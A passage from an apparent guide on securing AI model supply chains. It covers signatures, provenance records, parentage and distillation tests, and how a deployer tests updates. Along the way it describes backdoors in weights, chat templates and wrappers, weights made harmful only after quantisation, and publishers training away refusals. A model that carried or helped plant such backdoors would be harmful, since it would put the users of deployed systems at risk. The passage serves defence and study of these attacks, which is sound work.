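3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 5%, that is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The gain shrinks quickly if the thefts are not independent, for example when one person manages the laptops that hold all three keys.

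Independent signers matter even more when the publisher is dishonest. Three employees who answer to the same owner may all sign a malicious update. If one required signature came from a university laboratory or a child-safety organisation, the publisher could not release the update alone. The outside signer would have to test the model, because approving updates without testing them would add no protection against the publisher.

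TUF's thresholds exist for ordinary software, and Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the root certificate its users trust. The signing schemes NVIDIA and IBM describe for their models each check for a single signer. An OMS signature is a separate file, so two organisations could each sign the same model and a deployer could require both signatures. Neither NVIDIA nor IBM asks its users to require a second signature.

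Outsiders could also sign their test results. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed statement, or attestation: that a model has a certain digest, that somebody made it by a certain process, and that it has a certain property. A testing laboratory could use the last kind to state that the model with a given digest refused 480 of 500 harmful requests. The tutoring company could then set its servers to reject any model without such a statement from a laboratory it trusts. If the publisher replaced the weights in September, the digest would change and the laboratory's March statement would not apply to the new weights.

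Such a system depends on the laboratory being honest and its test being good. Under CoSAI's approach, deployers stop trusting whoever signed a false statement, which helps only after someone discovers that it is false. A backdoor could pass the laboratory's test as easily as the company's own. Still, the publisher would have to deceive a second organisation.

The tools for signing test results exist, but the practice has barely started. OMS can carry extra fields, and anyone can sign a separate statement about a digest. CoSAI puts structured statements about a model's properties in the highest of its three maturity levels, above basic signing and signatures that link a model to its sources. Its paper gives no example of an outside laboratory signing safety results for a public model.

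Existing public logs, such as Rekor, can expose a dishonest publisher who sends one customer a different model. Suppose the publisher sends the tutoring company a poisoned model and everyone else the sound one. If the company accepts only signatures that appear in Rekor, the publisher has to log the poisoned version too. Anyone monitoring the log for the publisher's identity would see a signed digest that matched nothing in the public repository. The publisher could not remove the entry or plausibly claim that the change had happened earlier.

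The log would do less to expose a malicious update sent to everyone. It would show that the publisher had signed something new in September, which the repository's history already shows. Rekor holds the model's digest, not the model, so an observer could not tell from the entry whether the new version still refused dangerous requests. Signatures made with an ordinary private key or company certificate need not appear in a public log.

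### When the signature covers only some files

A publisher might sign only the weights, since they are the largest files and the ones people think of as the model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested the consequences in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They left each model's weights alone and changed the wrapper (the code that prepares the model's input and handles its output) and a settings file it reads. The altered wrapper made a visible but harmless change to the model's answers, such as adding a banner.

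With no defence in place, the change came through in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main test. When the signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings, it still came through in 75% to 82%. The hidden condition in the wrapper worked every time, so the drop doesn't mean that partial signing stopped some of the attacks. Arif and colleagues attribute the missing cases to things like output formatting and filtering. Signing every file, including the wrapper and settings, blocked the attack completely, because any edit then broke the signature.

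The result is unsurprising, since someone who runs an attacker's code should expect the attacker's output, but it is a useful warning about what a "signed" label can leave out. The altered wrappers barely affected most measures of ability. In one test, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a deployer who only repeated an ability test would probably have missed the change.

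A signature on the weights alone would have stayed valid when Mir2k replaced its chat templates on a hub. OMS can cover the template and everything else, but the deployer still has to check what the manifest lists. Under IBM's instructions, for instance, the checking program skips two items that git uses for its own records. That is reasonable, but a longer list of exceptions could let through a file that changes the model's behaviour. The program should also reject any file on disk that the manifest doesn't list.

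### Checking a model as it loads

A deployer may want to check a model every time it loads, because someone could alter the files after the download. Checking during a download adds almost no delay, but checking files already on a fast local disk can add a noticeable one. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Some servers also move weights straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, bypassing the ordinary processor.

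Sentry does the check on the GPU. A standard digest function works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, which wastes a processor that can do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry offers two methods that avoid this:

- A **Merkle tree** divides the data into blocks and computes a digest for each block separately. It then combines the digests in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one remains. A change to any block changes the final digest.
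- A **lattice hash** also starts with separate blocks but adds their digests together, discarding anything above a fixed limit. Each block's position goes into its digest, so swapping two blocks changes the total.

For example, if three blocks have digests 5, 9 and 4 and the limit is 16, the sum is 18, which leaves 2 after subtracting 16. If a new version changes the middle block's digest to 12, the program can subtract 9 from the old total of 2 and add 12, which gives 5, without processing the other blocks again. Real digests are far longer, since numbers this small would be easy to match by chance.

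In its best results, Sentry checked models 269 times as fast as the baseline on an ordinary processor, and datasets 180 times as fast. Sentry can also record a digest for each layer of a model. If a publisher claimed to have retrained only the last few layers, these digests would show whether other layers had changed too.

Sentry checks the weights after they are loaded into the GPU's memory, so it would catch a change that someone made on disk after an earlier check. A deployer would still need to check the template and other text files separately. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign the models are honest and secure, so a faster check wouldn't protect against a publisher who signs a malicious update.

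### Who signs models today

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. Each version has its own signature, and the web page shows a "Signed" badge. One of the examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it proves that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match Meta's original.

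Users still have to check signatures manually. For a model inside one of NVIDIA's ready-made packages, the user has to find a 64-character identifier, look up the matching version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run the checking program. The package automatically checks its downloads for errors, but NVIDIA describes the signature check as a separate step. A busy team could easily see the badge and skip that check.

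Some publishers on Hugging Face sign their models too. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models there. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks.

Hugging Face itself offers the older GPG method. A GPG signature on a commit covers the whole repository, because the commit hash depends on every file in it. But publishers have to set up signing themselves, and the download library doesn't normally check the signature. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated forum thread, a reply on behalf of the company said that it did not publish users' public keys in a common place. This suggests that outsiders at the time could see the badge but often could not repeat the check. In mid-2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists GPG signing and malware scanning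 among the hub's security features, but not OMS. That list is a summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the hub doesn't support OMS.

Programs that run models seldom check signatures by default. Kliukovkin found that deployers still had to check them manually in July 2026, even when publishers signed their models. The closest thing to an automatic check was an add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also distributes. It checks a model's files before the server starts, but only on servers that an administrator has labelled for it.

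Part of the reason may be that signing tools are still hard to use. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. With Sigstore, the practitioners no longer had to manage long-lived keys, but they had trouble fitting it into existing systems. They also worried about privacy, understandably, since each signature puts an identity in a public log. The sample probably leans towards people who like the technology, because the researchers recruited partly through the steering committee of a related project. One of the researchers had also co-written the 2022 paper that presented Sigstore.

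A larger study, *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026), found the same shift in where the difficulty lies. It analysed about 3,900 problem reports from five families of signing tools, dated between November 2021 and November 2025. Complaints were especially common about the command-line programs, the rules for which signers to accept, and signature checking. Reports rose over time for one tool and declined for several, which could mean that those tools had improved or that fewer people were trying them. Both studies looked at software in general, and people who work with models may have more difficulty, since many have never signed anything.

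A deployer has to set the right rules for which signers to accept. If the tutoring company's rules are too loose, an attacker's signature will pass, but if they are so strict that harmless changes keep stopping the servers, somebody may switch the check off.

The company can also sign models itself, without waiting for the publisher to start signing them. After testing a revision, it could sign the files with its own key and set its servers to accept only models with that signature. Someone who broke into the storage could then no longer get an altered model accepted by editing the list of approved digests to match it. Unlike the publisher's signature, the company's would also show that someone at the company had tested and approved the files. The servers would still need to check that a model is the current approved version, since a model the company signed last year and later withdrew would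 still have a valid signature.

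## Checking what a model was made from

A signature can show the tutoring company who released its model, but not whether the model started from Qwen or learned from the teacher in its name. The weakest evidence of that history, or provenance, is what the publisher declares, for example on the model card. A signed record of how the publisher made the model is stronger, because the publisher can't quietly rewrite it later. The strongest evidence comes from outsiders who recompute part of the work or test the finished model, because they don't have to trust the publisher's account. So far, they can check only a few parts of a model's history this way.

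### What publishers declare

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, in a fixed format that software can read. It can cover the model's name, version, licence, datasets and known limits. If the company kept one for every model it used, it could search the lists when a dataset turned out to be poisoned, instead of rereading every model card.

For their July 2026 study of 97,940 Hugging Face models, Erfan and colleagues used an inventory tool that produces such lists. The tool, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, gathers information already in a repository, so the results show how much publishers disclose, but not whether that information is accurate.

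| Field | Share of models with it |
|---|---|
| Fields the format requires, such as its version number | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The tool also scores each list for completeness. The average was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. The tool probably missed some information that was there, since it found no statement of intended use in any of nearly 98,000 repositories. Still, a deployer who relied on these lists would usually learn a model's name and licence but very little about its training.

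A high score also gives little assurance. The top score went to 269 models, many of them quantised copies of well-known ones. Someone who quantises a model can copy the original publisher's documentation, which doesn't describe the conversion.

Software can fill in some of the missing fields. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that more than half of the entries on Hugging Face for licence and for how a model was derived (by fine-tuning or quantisation, for example) were empty. They trained a program to guess the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The method helps when honest publishers leave fields blank, but a dishonest publisher could mislead the program because publishers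 also write the configuration file and tags.

### Signed records of training

A publisher who signs an attestation about a model's training commits to a particular account of it. Much of the method comes from two projects in ordinary software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto. SLSA includes a format for recording the process that produced a file. in-toto connects the records of several steps and lets a user set rules about who may carry out each step and the order of the steps.

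For the tutoring model, the chain might have three steps:

1. A script sends prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Its record contains the digests of the prompts and the answers.
2. A training program reads the answers and the starting student, then writes new weights. Its record contains the digests of all three.
3. A test program reads the new weights and writes the refusal results. Its record contains the digests of the weights and the results.

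The company's software can then check that the answers in step 2 have the same digest as those in step 1, and that the weights in step 3 are the ones it downloaded. If someone replaced the answers between steps 1 and 2, the digests would not match. But the publisher's computers write these records, so a dishonest publisher can sign a consistent set of false ones.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) use trusted hardware to try to make such lies harder. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, and sign a statement of which software is running there. In Atlas, a program computes the digest of every input, checks each digest against a public log, and monitors the training as it runs in the protected area. It then signs a record of the step with a hardware-generated key. Each record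 includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace the final model back to the original data.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning a search-ranking model and BERT, a language model from 2018. In these preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. Large models train mostly on graphics processors, though, and the researchers say hardware support for attesting those was still incomplete. All three researchers work for Intel, whose hardware the prototype uses.

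Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known weaknesses and that the people who run the log are honest. It doesn't defend against physical attacks, which is reasonable when a publisher rents machines from a cloud company, but less so when the publisher owns the machines and is the one under suspicion.

Erfan and colleagues describe two other research systems that take similar approaches. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training. AICert ties the training settings, the datasets' digests and the model's outputs to proof from the hardware.

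Even an accurate record does not show that the training was harmless. A publisher could train a model on thousands of examples of answering dangerous questions and truthfully attest to every step. If the publisher kept the data secret, outsiders would see only a digest of it and could not tell from that what the examples contain.

### What a distillation record should contain

A useful record for a distilled model has to bind everything that could change the model's behaviour. The last column of this table assumes the record is true.

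| Item | What the record should contain | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Commit hash, file digests and the settings used to generate answers | A different teacher from the one in the name |
| Starting student | Commit hash and file digests | An undisclosed start from a raw or uncensored model |
| Training data | Digests of the prompts, the answers and the set left after filtering | Examples added or removed without notice |
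| Code | Commit hash of the training program and versions of its libraries | A different program from the one the publisher released |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes, random seed, chat format and the teacher's share of the loss | A change in format that weakens refusals without notice |
| Final files | Digests of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template | The same record attached to another model |
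| Safety results | Digest of the tested model, the questions, the answers and the scores, signed by whoever ran the test | March's results quoted for September's weights |

As with a model's files, one signature should cover the whole set, so that nobody can mix parts of different records.

The record is most useful when the company can compare it with an earlier one. If the September release came with the note "improved distillation", the company could compare the September record with March's to see which rows had changed. A new teacher and new answers would fit the note, but a new starting student would not, so the company would have good reason to ask about it before testing anything.

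Few publishers would want to release all of their training data, but they could show it to an auditor. The auditor would compute the data's digest, compare it with the record and report on what a model would learn from the examples.

### When the teacher is a closed model

Suppose the tutoring model's publisher used Claude as the teacher, through Anthropic's paid API. The publisher never has Claude's weights, so it can't record their digest, but it can record the model name it requested, the date, the settings and the text it received.

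If the teacher were an open-weight model, an auditor could download the recorded revision, send it a sample of the prompts and compare the answers with the training data. With a closed model, the auditor has to hope that the developer still offers the same version and hasn't changed it while keeping the name. The answers may also vary from one request to the next, so a mismatch would prove little.

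Unless the developer signs its model's answers, the publisher can generate them with a cheaper model, edit them or delete the refusals, and then sign the result as Claude's work. Trusted hardware could in principle record that a program received certain text from Anthropic's servers. That would be much better evidence than the publisher's word, but it wouldn't identify the weights that produced the text.

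The rest of the record, which covers the starting student, the final files and the safety results, is still useful without access to the teacher. The company can probably learn more from it than from the teacher about how the model will respond to a child's dangerous question.

### Recomputing a quantised copy

Quantisation takes far less computing than training, so an outsider can repeat it. Someone who doubts a converter can download the source weights, convert them again and compare the result with the published file. If the weights match exactly, the converter did not tamper with them.

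Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether popular copies come with enough information for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no weight file. They looked for four things in the other 198:

- the source weights at full precision
- the version of the quantising software
- the calibration file, if the converter used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text
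- details of how the converter built the software, such as the compiler and the type of processor

None of the 198 had all four. The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of them, under a fairly generous rule, but not one recorded the build. The GGUF format has no field for the build. Converters could have put it on the model card, but only 19 cards included even the software's release number. The missing records are therefore due as much to a gap in the format as to carelessness by converters.

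The build affects the result because different builds can round numbers differently. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round once at the end and others also round after the multiplication. With three significant figures, 1.05 × 1.05 + 0.003 comes to 1.11 with one rounding and 1.10 with two. During quantisation, a difference like this can change the scale the software uses for a block of weights, which changes the numbers it stores. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different files.

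Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories, all by the same converter. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they matched one. They then added two missing settings: the software's rounding method and the precision the converter had chosen for each part of the model. With these settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. The file that never matched was made with an older release of the software, whose output depended on further details of the machine.

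They could not recreate the calibration file. They ran the same model over the same sample text, but none of the 186 entries came out identical. When they quantised one model with their own version of the calibration file, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data changed. Anyone who converts a model and wants others to be able to check the copy therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

A checker who accepts small differences as rounding can miss tampering that only an exact match would rule out. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with about 1.1 billion weights, stored in the format they studied, up to two million small random edits could pass as ordinary variation. Random edits are unlikely to help an attacker, but a few carefully chosen ones, each small enough to look like rounding, changed how the model completed two simple sentences.

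Exact matches can be easy to get. Changing one setting in llama.cpp, which does the quantising, made the output identical on both types of processor for all four formats in the main test. Any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. The changed setting was still not the default in September 2026.

### A faithful copy of a bad model

An exact match shows that the converter didn't tamper with the model, but it doesn't show that the publisher's source weights are safe. If the publisher removed the model's refusals in September and a volunteer converted the result faithfully, anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file, and the check would pass.

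Liu and Tsai also cite earlier research in which an attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally and become harmful only after quantisation. The converter does nothing wrong, and tests of the original reveal no problem. The tutoring company should therefore run its safety tests on the quantised copy it plans to use, even if it has already tested the original.

The calibration file leaves a smaller gap, because the converter chooses it and it influences the stored numbers. If the file comes with the copy, an outsider can reproduce its effect exactly, but that does not show that the converter chose it in good faith.

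### Testing parentage from the weights

Outsiders can also test whether one model descends from another, even if the publisher has recorded nothing. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the models' weights.

A language model contains layers of small calculating units, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. But if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 500 in the copy will usually still resemble unit 500 in the original.

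The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one many times and measures again. If k of T shuffled versions are at least as similar as the real one, the chance of seeing such a result between unrelated models is about:

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is as similar as the real model, p is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also use a faster calculation that can give much smaller p-values. They compared the 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in its original training.

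A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units after training, which defeats this test. The researchers therefore designed a second version that first matches up similar units. It also works between models with different architectures and correctly traced parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

Simpler comparisons can miss heavily altered copies. In *AttnDiff* (2026), one measure of similarity between weights gave 0.9985 for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but only 0.53 for one trained on another 500 billion. The paper's proposed method compares patterns in how models use attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, and its scores stayed above 0.985 for every model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the method also worked after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller.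 These similarity scores don't measure how often the method would be wrong.

### Testing parentage from the answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the models' answers to test whether one was derived from another. They send thousands of short random prompts to the model and its suspected parent, and count how often both predict the same next token. They do the same with unrelated models, called controls, because any two language models agree some of the time.

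Suppose the tutoring model agrees with Qwen on 550 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. If it were really no closer to Qwen than to the control, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts for each model. The test found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, as the tutoring company would, nearly all the reported relationships were real.

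The test needs well-chosen controls. With only four random controls from the more varied of the two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model looks related to any other coding model. The researchers also assumed that publishers were not trying to evade the test. A publisher who knew how it worked might be able to change enough of a model's answers to hide the relationship.

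### Tracing a distilled student to its teacher

These tests look for what a model inherits from its parent. A fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's weights, but a distilled student starts from other weights and learns from the teacher's answers. Zhu and colleagues class a student trained from its own random initialization as independent of its teacher, even if the teacher generated all of the student's training data. If the company ran their test on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the test should detect Qwen but no trace of R1.

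Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how surprising each model finds them, using the average loss per token. A candidate's score is:

score = loss of the earlier model − loss of the student

Suppose R1's answers have a loss of 0.90 under the original Qwen model and 0.60 under the student, which gives a score of 0.30. Another candidate's answers go from 0.65 to 0.55, a score of 0.10. The second candidate's answers have a lower loss under the student, but they also had a lower loss under Qwen before distillation. Distillation reduced the loss on R1's answers more, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

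The method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven public models in the main comparison. All seven had learned from R1, so this is weaker evidence that it can identify other teachers. In the researchers' own experiments, with three teachers and 19 students, it was right every time under standard instructions. When the teacher had written its answers under unusual instructions, it was right for only two of four students, or three after an adjustment.

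A company that doubts the named teacher must ask whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all, which is harder to determine. Guessing would be right half the time in the researchers' test. Their method was right 82.9% of the time for new students of teachers it had been tuned on, but 60.5% of the time for students of other teachers. For students of those other teachers, it also named a wrong teacher in five of 19 cases when the real one was missing from the list.

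Closed teachers are the hardest case here too. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning, as companies often do with closed models, the method had only the final answers and did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception because it used unusual characters often enough that its students did too, but the researchers treat this as a clue, not proof.

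A closed model's developer could make detection easier by marking the model's answers in advance. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) adjust a teacher's output so that students trained on it pick up a detectable pattern, with little loss of quality. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that detection methods often depend on such marks. Rawat and colleagues warn that further training can often weaken or remove them. A developer would also have more reason to use the marks to catch unauthorised copies than to vouch for a stranger's model.

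Some methods need no marks. The one Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* uses only the student's weights and access to the possible teachers. They tested it on image classifiers and image generators, so it is unclear how well it would work on a chat model.

Even a correct match may not identify a model's main source. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, their method could identify the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 of its answers. A publisher might therefore pass the test by training a model on a few dozen answers from a famous teacher, even if nearly everything the model knew came from elsewhere.

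### Why the right parent does not make a model safe

The easiest way to make the September update is to take the March model and train away its refusals. The result is descended from both the March model and Qwen, and a good parentage test should detect both relationships. The less an attacker changes, the more clearly the altered model will resemble its parent. Openly uncensored models are often real descendants of respected ones too.

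The company would learn more from a failed match. If the publisher described the September version as a small improvement but the test showed no relation to the March weights, someone may have swapped in a different model. The reason could be innocent, such as a switch to a new starting student, but the publisher should have mentioned it.

Nikolić and colleagues also suggest using parentage tests after an audit has shown a model to be unsafe, to find which of an organisation's other models descend from it. If the tutoring company learned that a Qwen derivative had a backdoor, it could test whether its other models were related to that derivative, including those whose cards never mentioned it. The test could miss one or two in every ten descendants, and the company would still need to examine any matching model for the backdoor.

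## Testing a new version before accepting it

A parentage test may confirm that the September model descends from the March one, but it doesn't show how the September model behaves, so the tutoring company should treat the update as a new model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, gives similar advice about rented models, saying that a change of model should be treated as a separate release, not a routine library update. A new model may interpret the same standing instruction differently, so the company also has to retest its instruction and filters with the new weights.

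### The order of work

1. Download the new revision to a separate machine and compare its digests with the list for the approved version.
2. Read every changed template, settings file and piece of code.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, harmless requests and ability tests.
4. Release the new version to a small share of users.
5. Keep the old version pinned and ready to load until the new one has run for some time without trouble.

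The easiest checks come first because they can make the others unnecessary. If a file has changed and the publisher's note doesn't explain it, the company can stop there and ask why.

### What each changed file can do

| Changed file | What the change can do | What a malware scan can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter any answer, remove refusals or add a backdoor | All of these, since none needs malicious code |
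| Chat template | Add, drop or reorder instructions before the model reads them | Instructions in ordinary language |
| Tokenizer | Split text differently, so that a familiar question looks unfamiliar to the model | Any effect on the answers |
| Configuration | Change the model's structure or the randomness of its answers, or point to custom code | Harmful settings, and sometimes the link to code |
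| Python code | Do whatever the server's permissions allow | New or well-disguised code |
| Model card | Persuade people to change a setting or run a script | Bad advice |

Malware scanners look mainly for code that would attack the computer. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI had scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them.

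A reviewer should read a changed configuration file as carefully as changed code. *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Zaban and Shani, who found the flaws, blame the danger of such flaws on a habit of treating files from model hubs as passive data.

A backdoor can also be in the chat template, as timdedid's was, or appear only after quantisation, so the company should test the exact files it plans to run.

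### Reading the chat template

A template is readable text, so it is the easiest dangerous file to check. The malicious templates in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer than ten added lines, while an ordinary template can run to hundreds. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files. A reviewer reading a whole template could also miss those lines, but a line-by-line comparison with the March version would show only the changes and would have immediately exposed an edit like Mir2k's.

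A first download has no earlier version to compare against. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) recommends using the original provider's template instead, and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, has released a free program that looks for suspicious conditions. A GGUF file can also contain a different template from the one its repository page displays. *Trust at Inference Time* (Hodgkinson) suggests checking for such mismatches, although most of those Hodgkinson found had innocent explanations, such as an uploader preparing the file for different software.

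Several people have scanned the templates on Hugging Face in bulk:

| Scan | Models covered | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | About 156,000 GGUF models | None |
| *Canary* | About 185,000 GGUF models, with over 130,000 templates | 24 templates |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 repositories |

Of the 24 templates that *Canary* lists, 20 try to run code on the user's machine. The other four change the model's behaviour without running code, and one of those is in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. On these figures, malicious templates are rare, perhaps one in several thousand models or fewer.

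The scans are less thorough than they appear from their totals. Hodgkinson's program downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is enough to get the template but not a program hidden at the end, where Mir2k put one. He also reduced the collection to roughly 50 templates before reading them, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the hub in April 2026. The hub had grown a little by then, but most of the gap probably comes from the projects' different rules for treating two templates as the same. A loose rule could merge a malicious template with the harmless one it copies.

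### Comparing refusals on the same requests

Suppose the company sends 300 harmful requests to both versions. The March version refuses 285 (95%) and the September version refuses 255 (85%). A standard two-sample test compares the rates:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are both 300, and p is the combined rate, 90%. The difference is 0.10 and the denominator is 0.0245, so z is about 4.1. If the versions were equally safe, a gap this large would appear less than once in 20,000 tests.

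Smaller drops are harder to detect this way. If the September version refuses 276 requests (92%), z is only 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. But the formula treats the answers as if they came from two unrelated sets of requests, and so throws away information. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, and both versions faced the same ones. McNemar's test uses only the requests whose outcome changed:

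z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that only the old version refused, and c is the number that only the new version refused. If b is 10 and c is 1, refusals still fall from 285 to 276, but z is now 2.7. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The paired comparison also gives the company just 11 pairs of answers to read. Someone can read them in a few minutes and might notice that all ten new failures concern self-harm.

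*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes tracking the share of requests whose outcome changed in either direction, here 11 out of 300, or 3.7%. An outcome is a category such as "answered" or "refused". If both versions answer a question about painkillers but the new one gives a dangerous dose, the figure stays the same, so the company has to score the content of the answers too. It should also run the March version against itself, because a model's answers vary between runs, so some outcomes will change even without an update.

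### Choosing the requests

*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The fixed set allows versions to be compared over time, but the fresh set matters more against a dishonest publisher, who could train a model to keep refusing the questions in well-known public tests and answer everything else.

Rewording helps for the same reason. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing programs that sort text into categories, makes altered copies of each test input and checks whether the result still holds. It stores the set with a digest, so nobody can change the questions between versions unnoticed. It then compares the versions only where both got the original input right, which separates new weaknesses from old ones. The tutoring company could adapt this by pairing each harmful request with a French translation and a copy in a twelve-year-old's spelling.

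The company also needs enough requests on each subject it cares about. If only five of the 300 requests concern eating disorders and the new version answers all five, the overall refusal rate falls by less than two points. But testing many subjects separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A drop on one subject is therefore a reason to write more requests about it and test again.

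*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that measured safety also changed with the prompt and with the settings that control how a model picks its words. Counting blank answers as safe would have lowered one model's unsafe rate to 11.7%. The company should test with the settings its service uses, and decide how to count blank answers before it sees any results.

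A fixed list of questions can't reveal a change that nobody thought to ask about. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a method in which another language model reads both versions' answers and proposes how the versions differ. The method was good at finding broad changes, such as longer answers or a different tone. It might detect that a tutor had become oddly flattering, provided the flattery appeared in the sampled answers.

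### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the 300 harmful requests but be useless as a tutor. So the company's test also needs questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as how vaccines use weakened viruses or why people become addicted to nicotine.

Public models really do fail in this way. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 12 public variants of two small models with the chat-trained versions, using 15 public tests and 12,538 prompts in all. Their measurements for five of the variants, in percentage points, were:

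| Variant | Loss of safety | Rise in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder, for programming | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| code-instruct, for programming | 3.1 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for using software tools | −18.5 | 29.7 |
| hh_harmful, trained on harmful data | 2.7 | 18.6 |
| Abliterated, with refusals deliberately removed | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A negative loss means that the model became safer. A company that tested Qwen3-1.7B-FC only on harmful requests would have seen a large improvement and missed that the model refused far more harmless questions than before. Ability also needs testing, since 10 of the 12 variants lost more than five points on knowledge and reasoning.

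### Accidental and deliberate losses look alike

The same table shows that a drop in safety is weak evidence of its cause. The programming model Sushi-Coder lost about five times as much safety as the model trained on harmful data, and seven times as much as the one whose makers tried to remove its refusals.

The eight Llama variants lost an average of 4.9 points of safety. One of them is the base model, which refuses less because it has had no chat training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The four Qwen variants lost no safety on average, but their refusal rate on harmless requests was 20 points higher. These averages do not describe the whole hub, because the models have only one to two billion parameters and Han and Takahashi chose well-documented variants, including some deliberately unsafe ones.

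Other work also finds that models can become less safe after ordinary training. Citing several earlier studies, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. The fine-tuned models released with *SafeTune* (2026), a toolkit for measuring and repairing such damage, also refuse less than the models they came from.

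An update that promises better reasoning, like the September one, needs especially careful testing. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to about 55% of the requests in the AILuminate test. Small Qwen and Llama models without reasoning training did so for 10.8% to 21.8% of requests, and large commercial models for 2.5% to 4.3%. The comparison is between different models, not successive versions of one, so reasoning training may explain only part of the gap.

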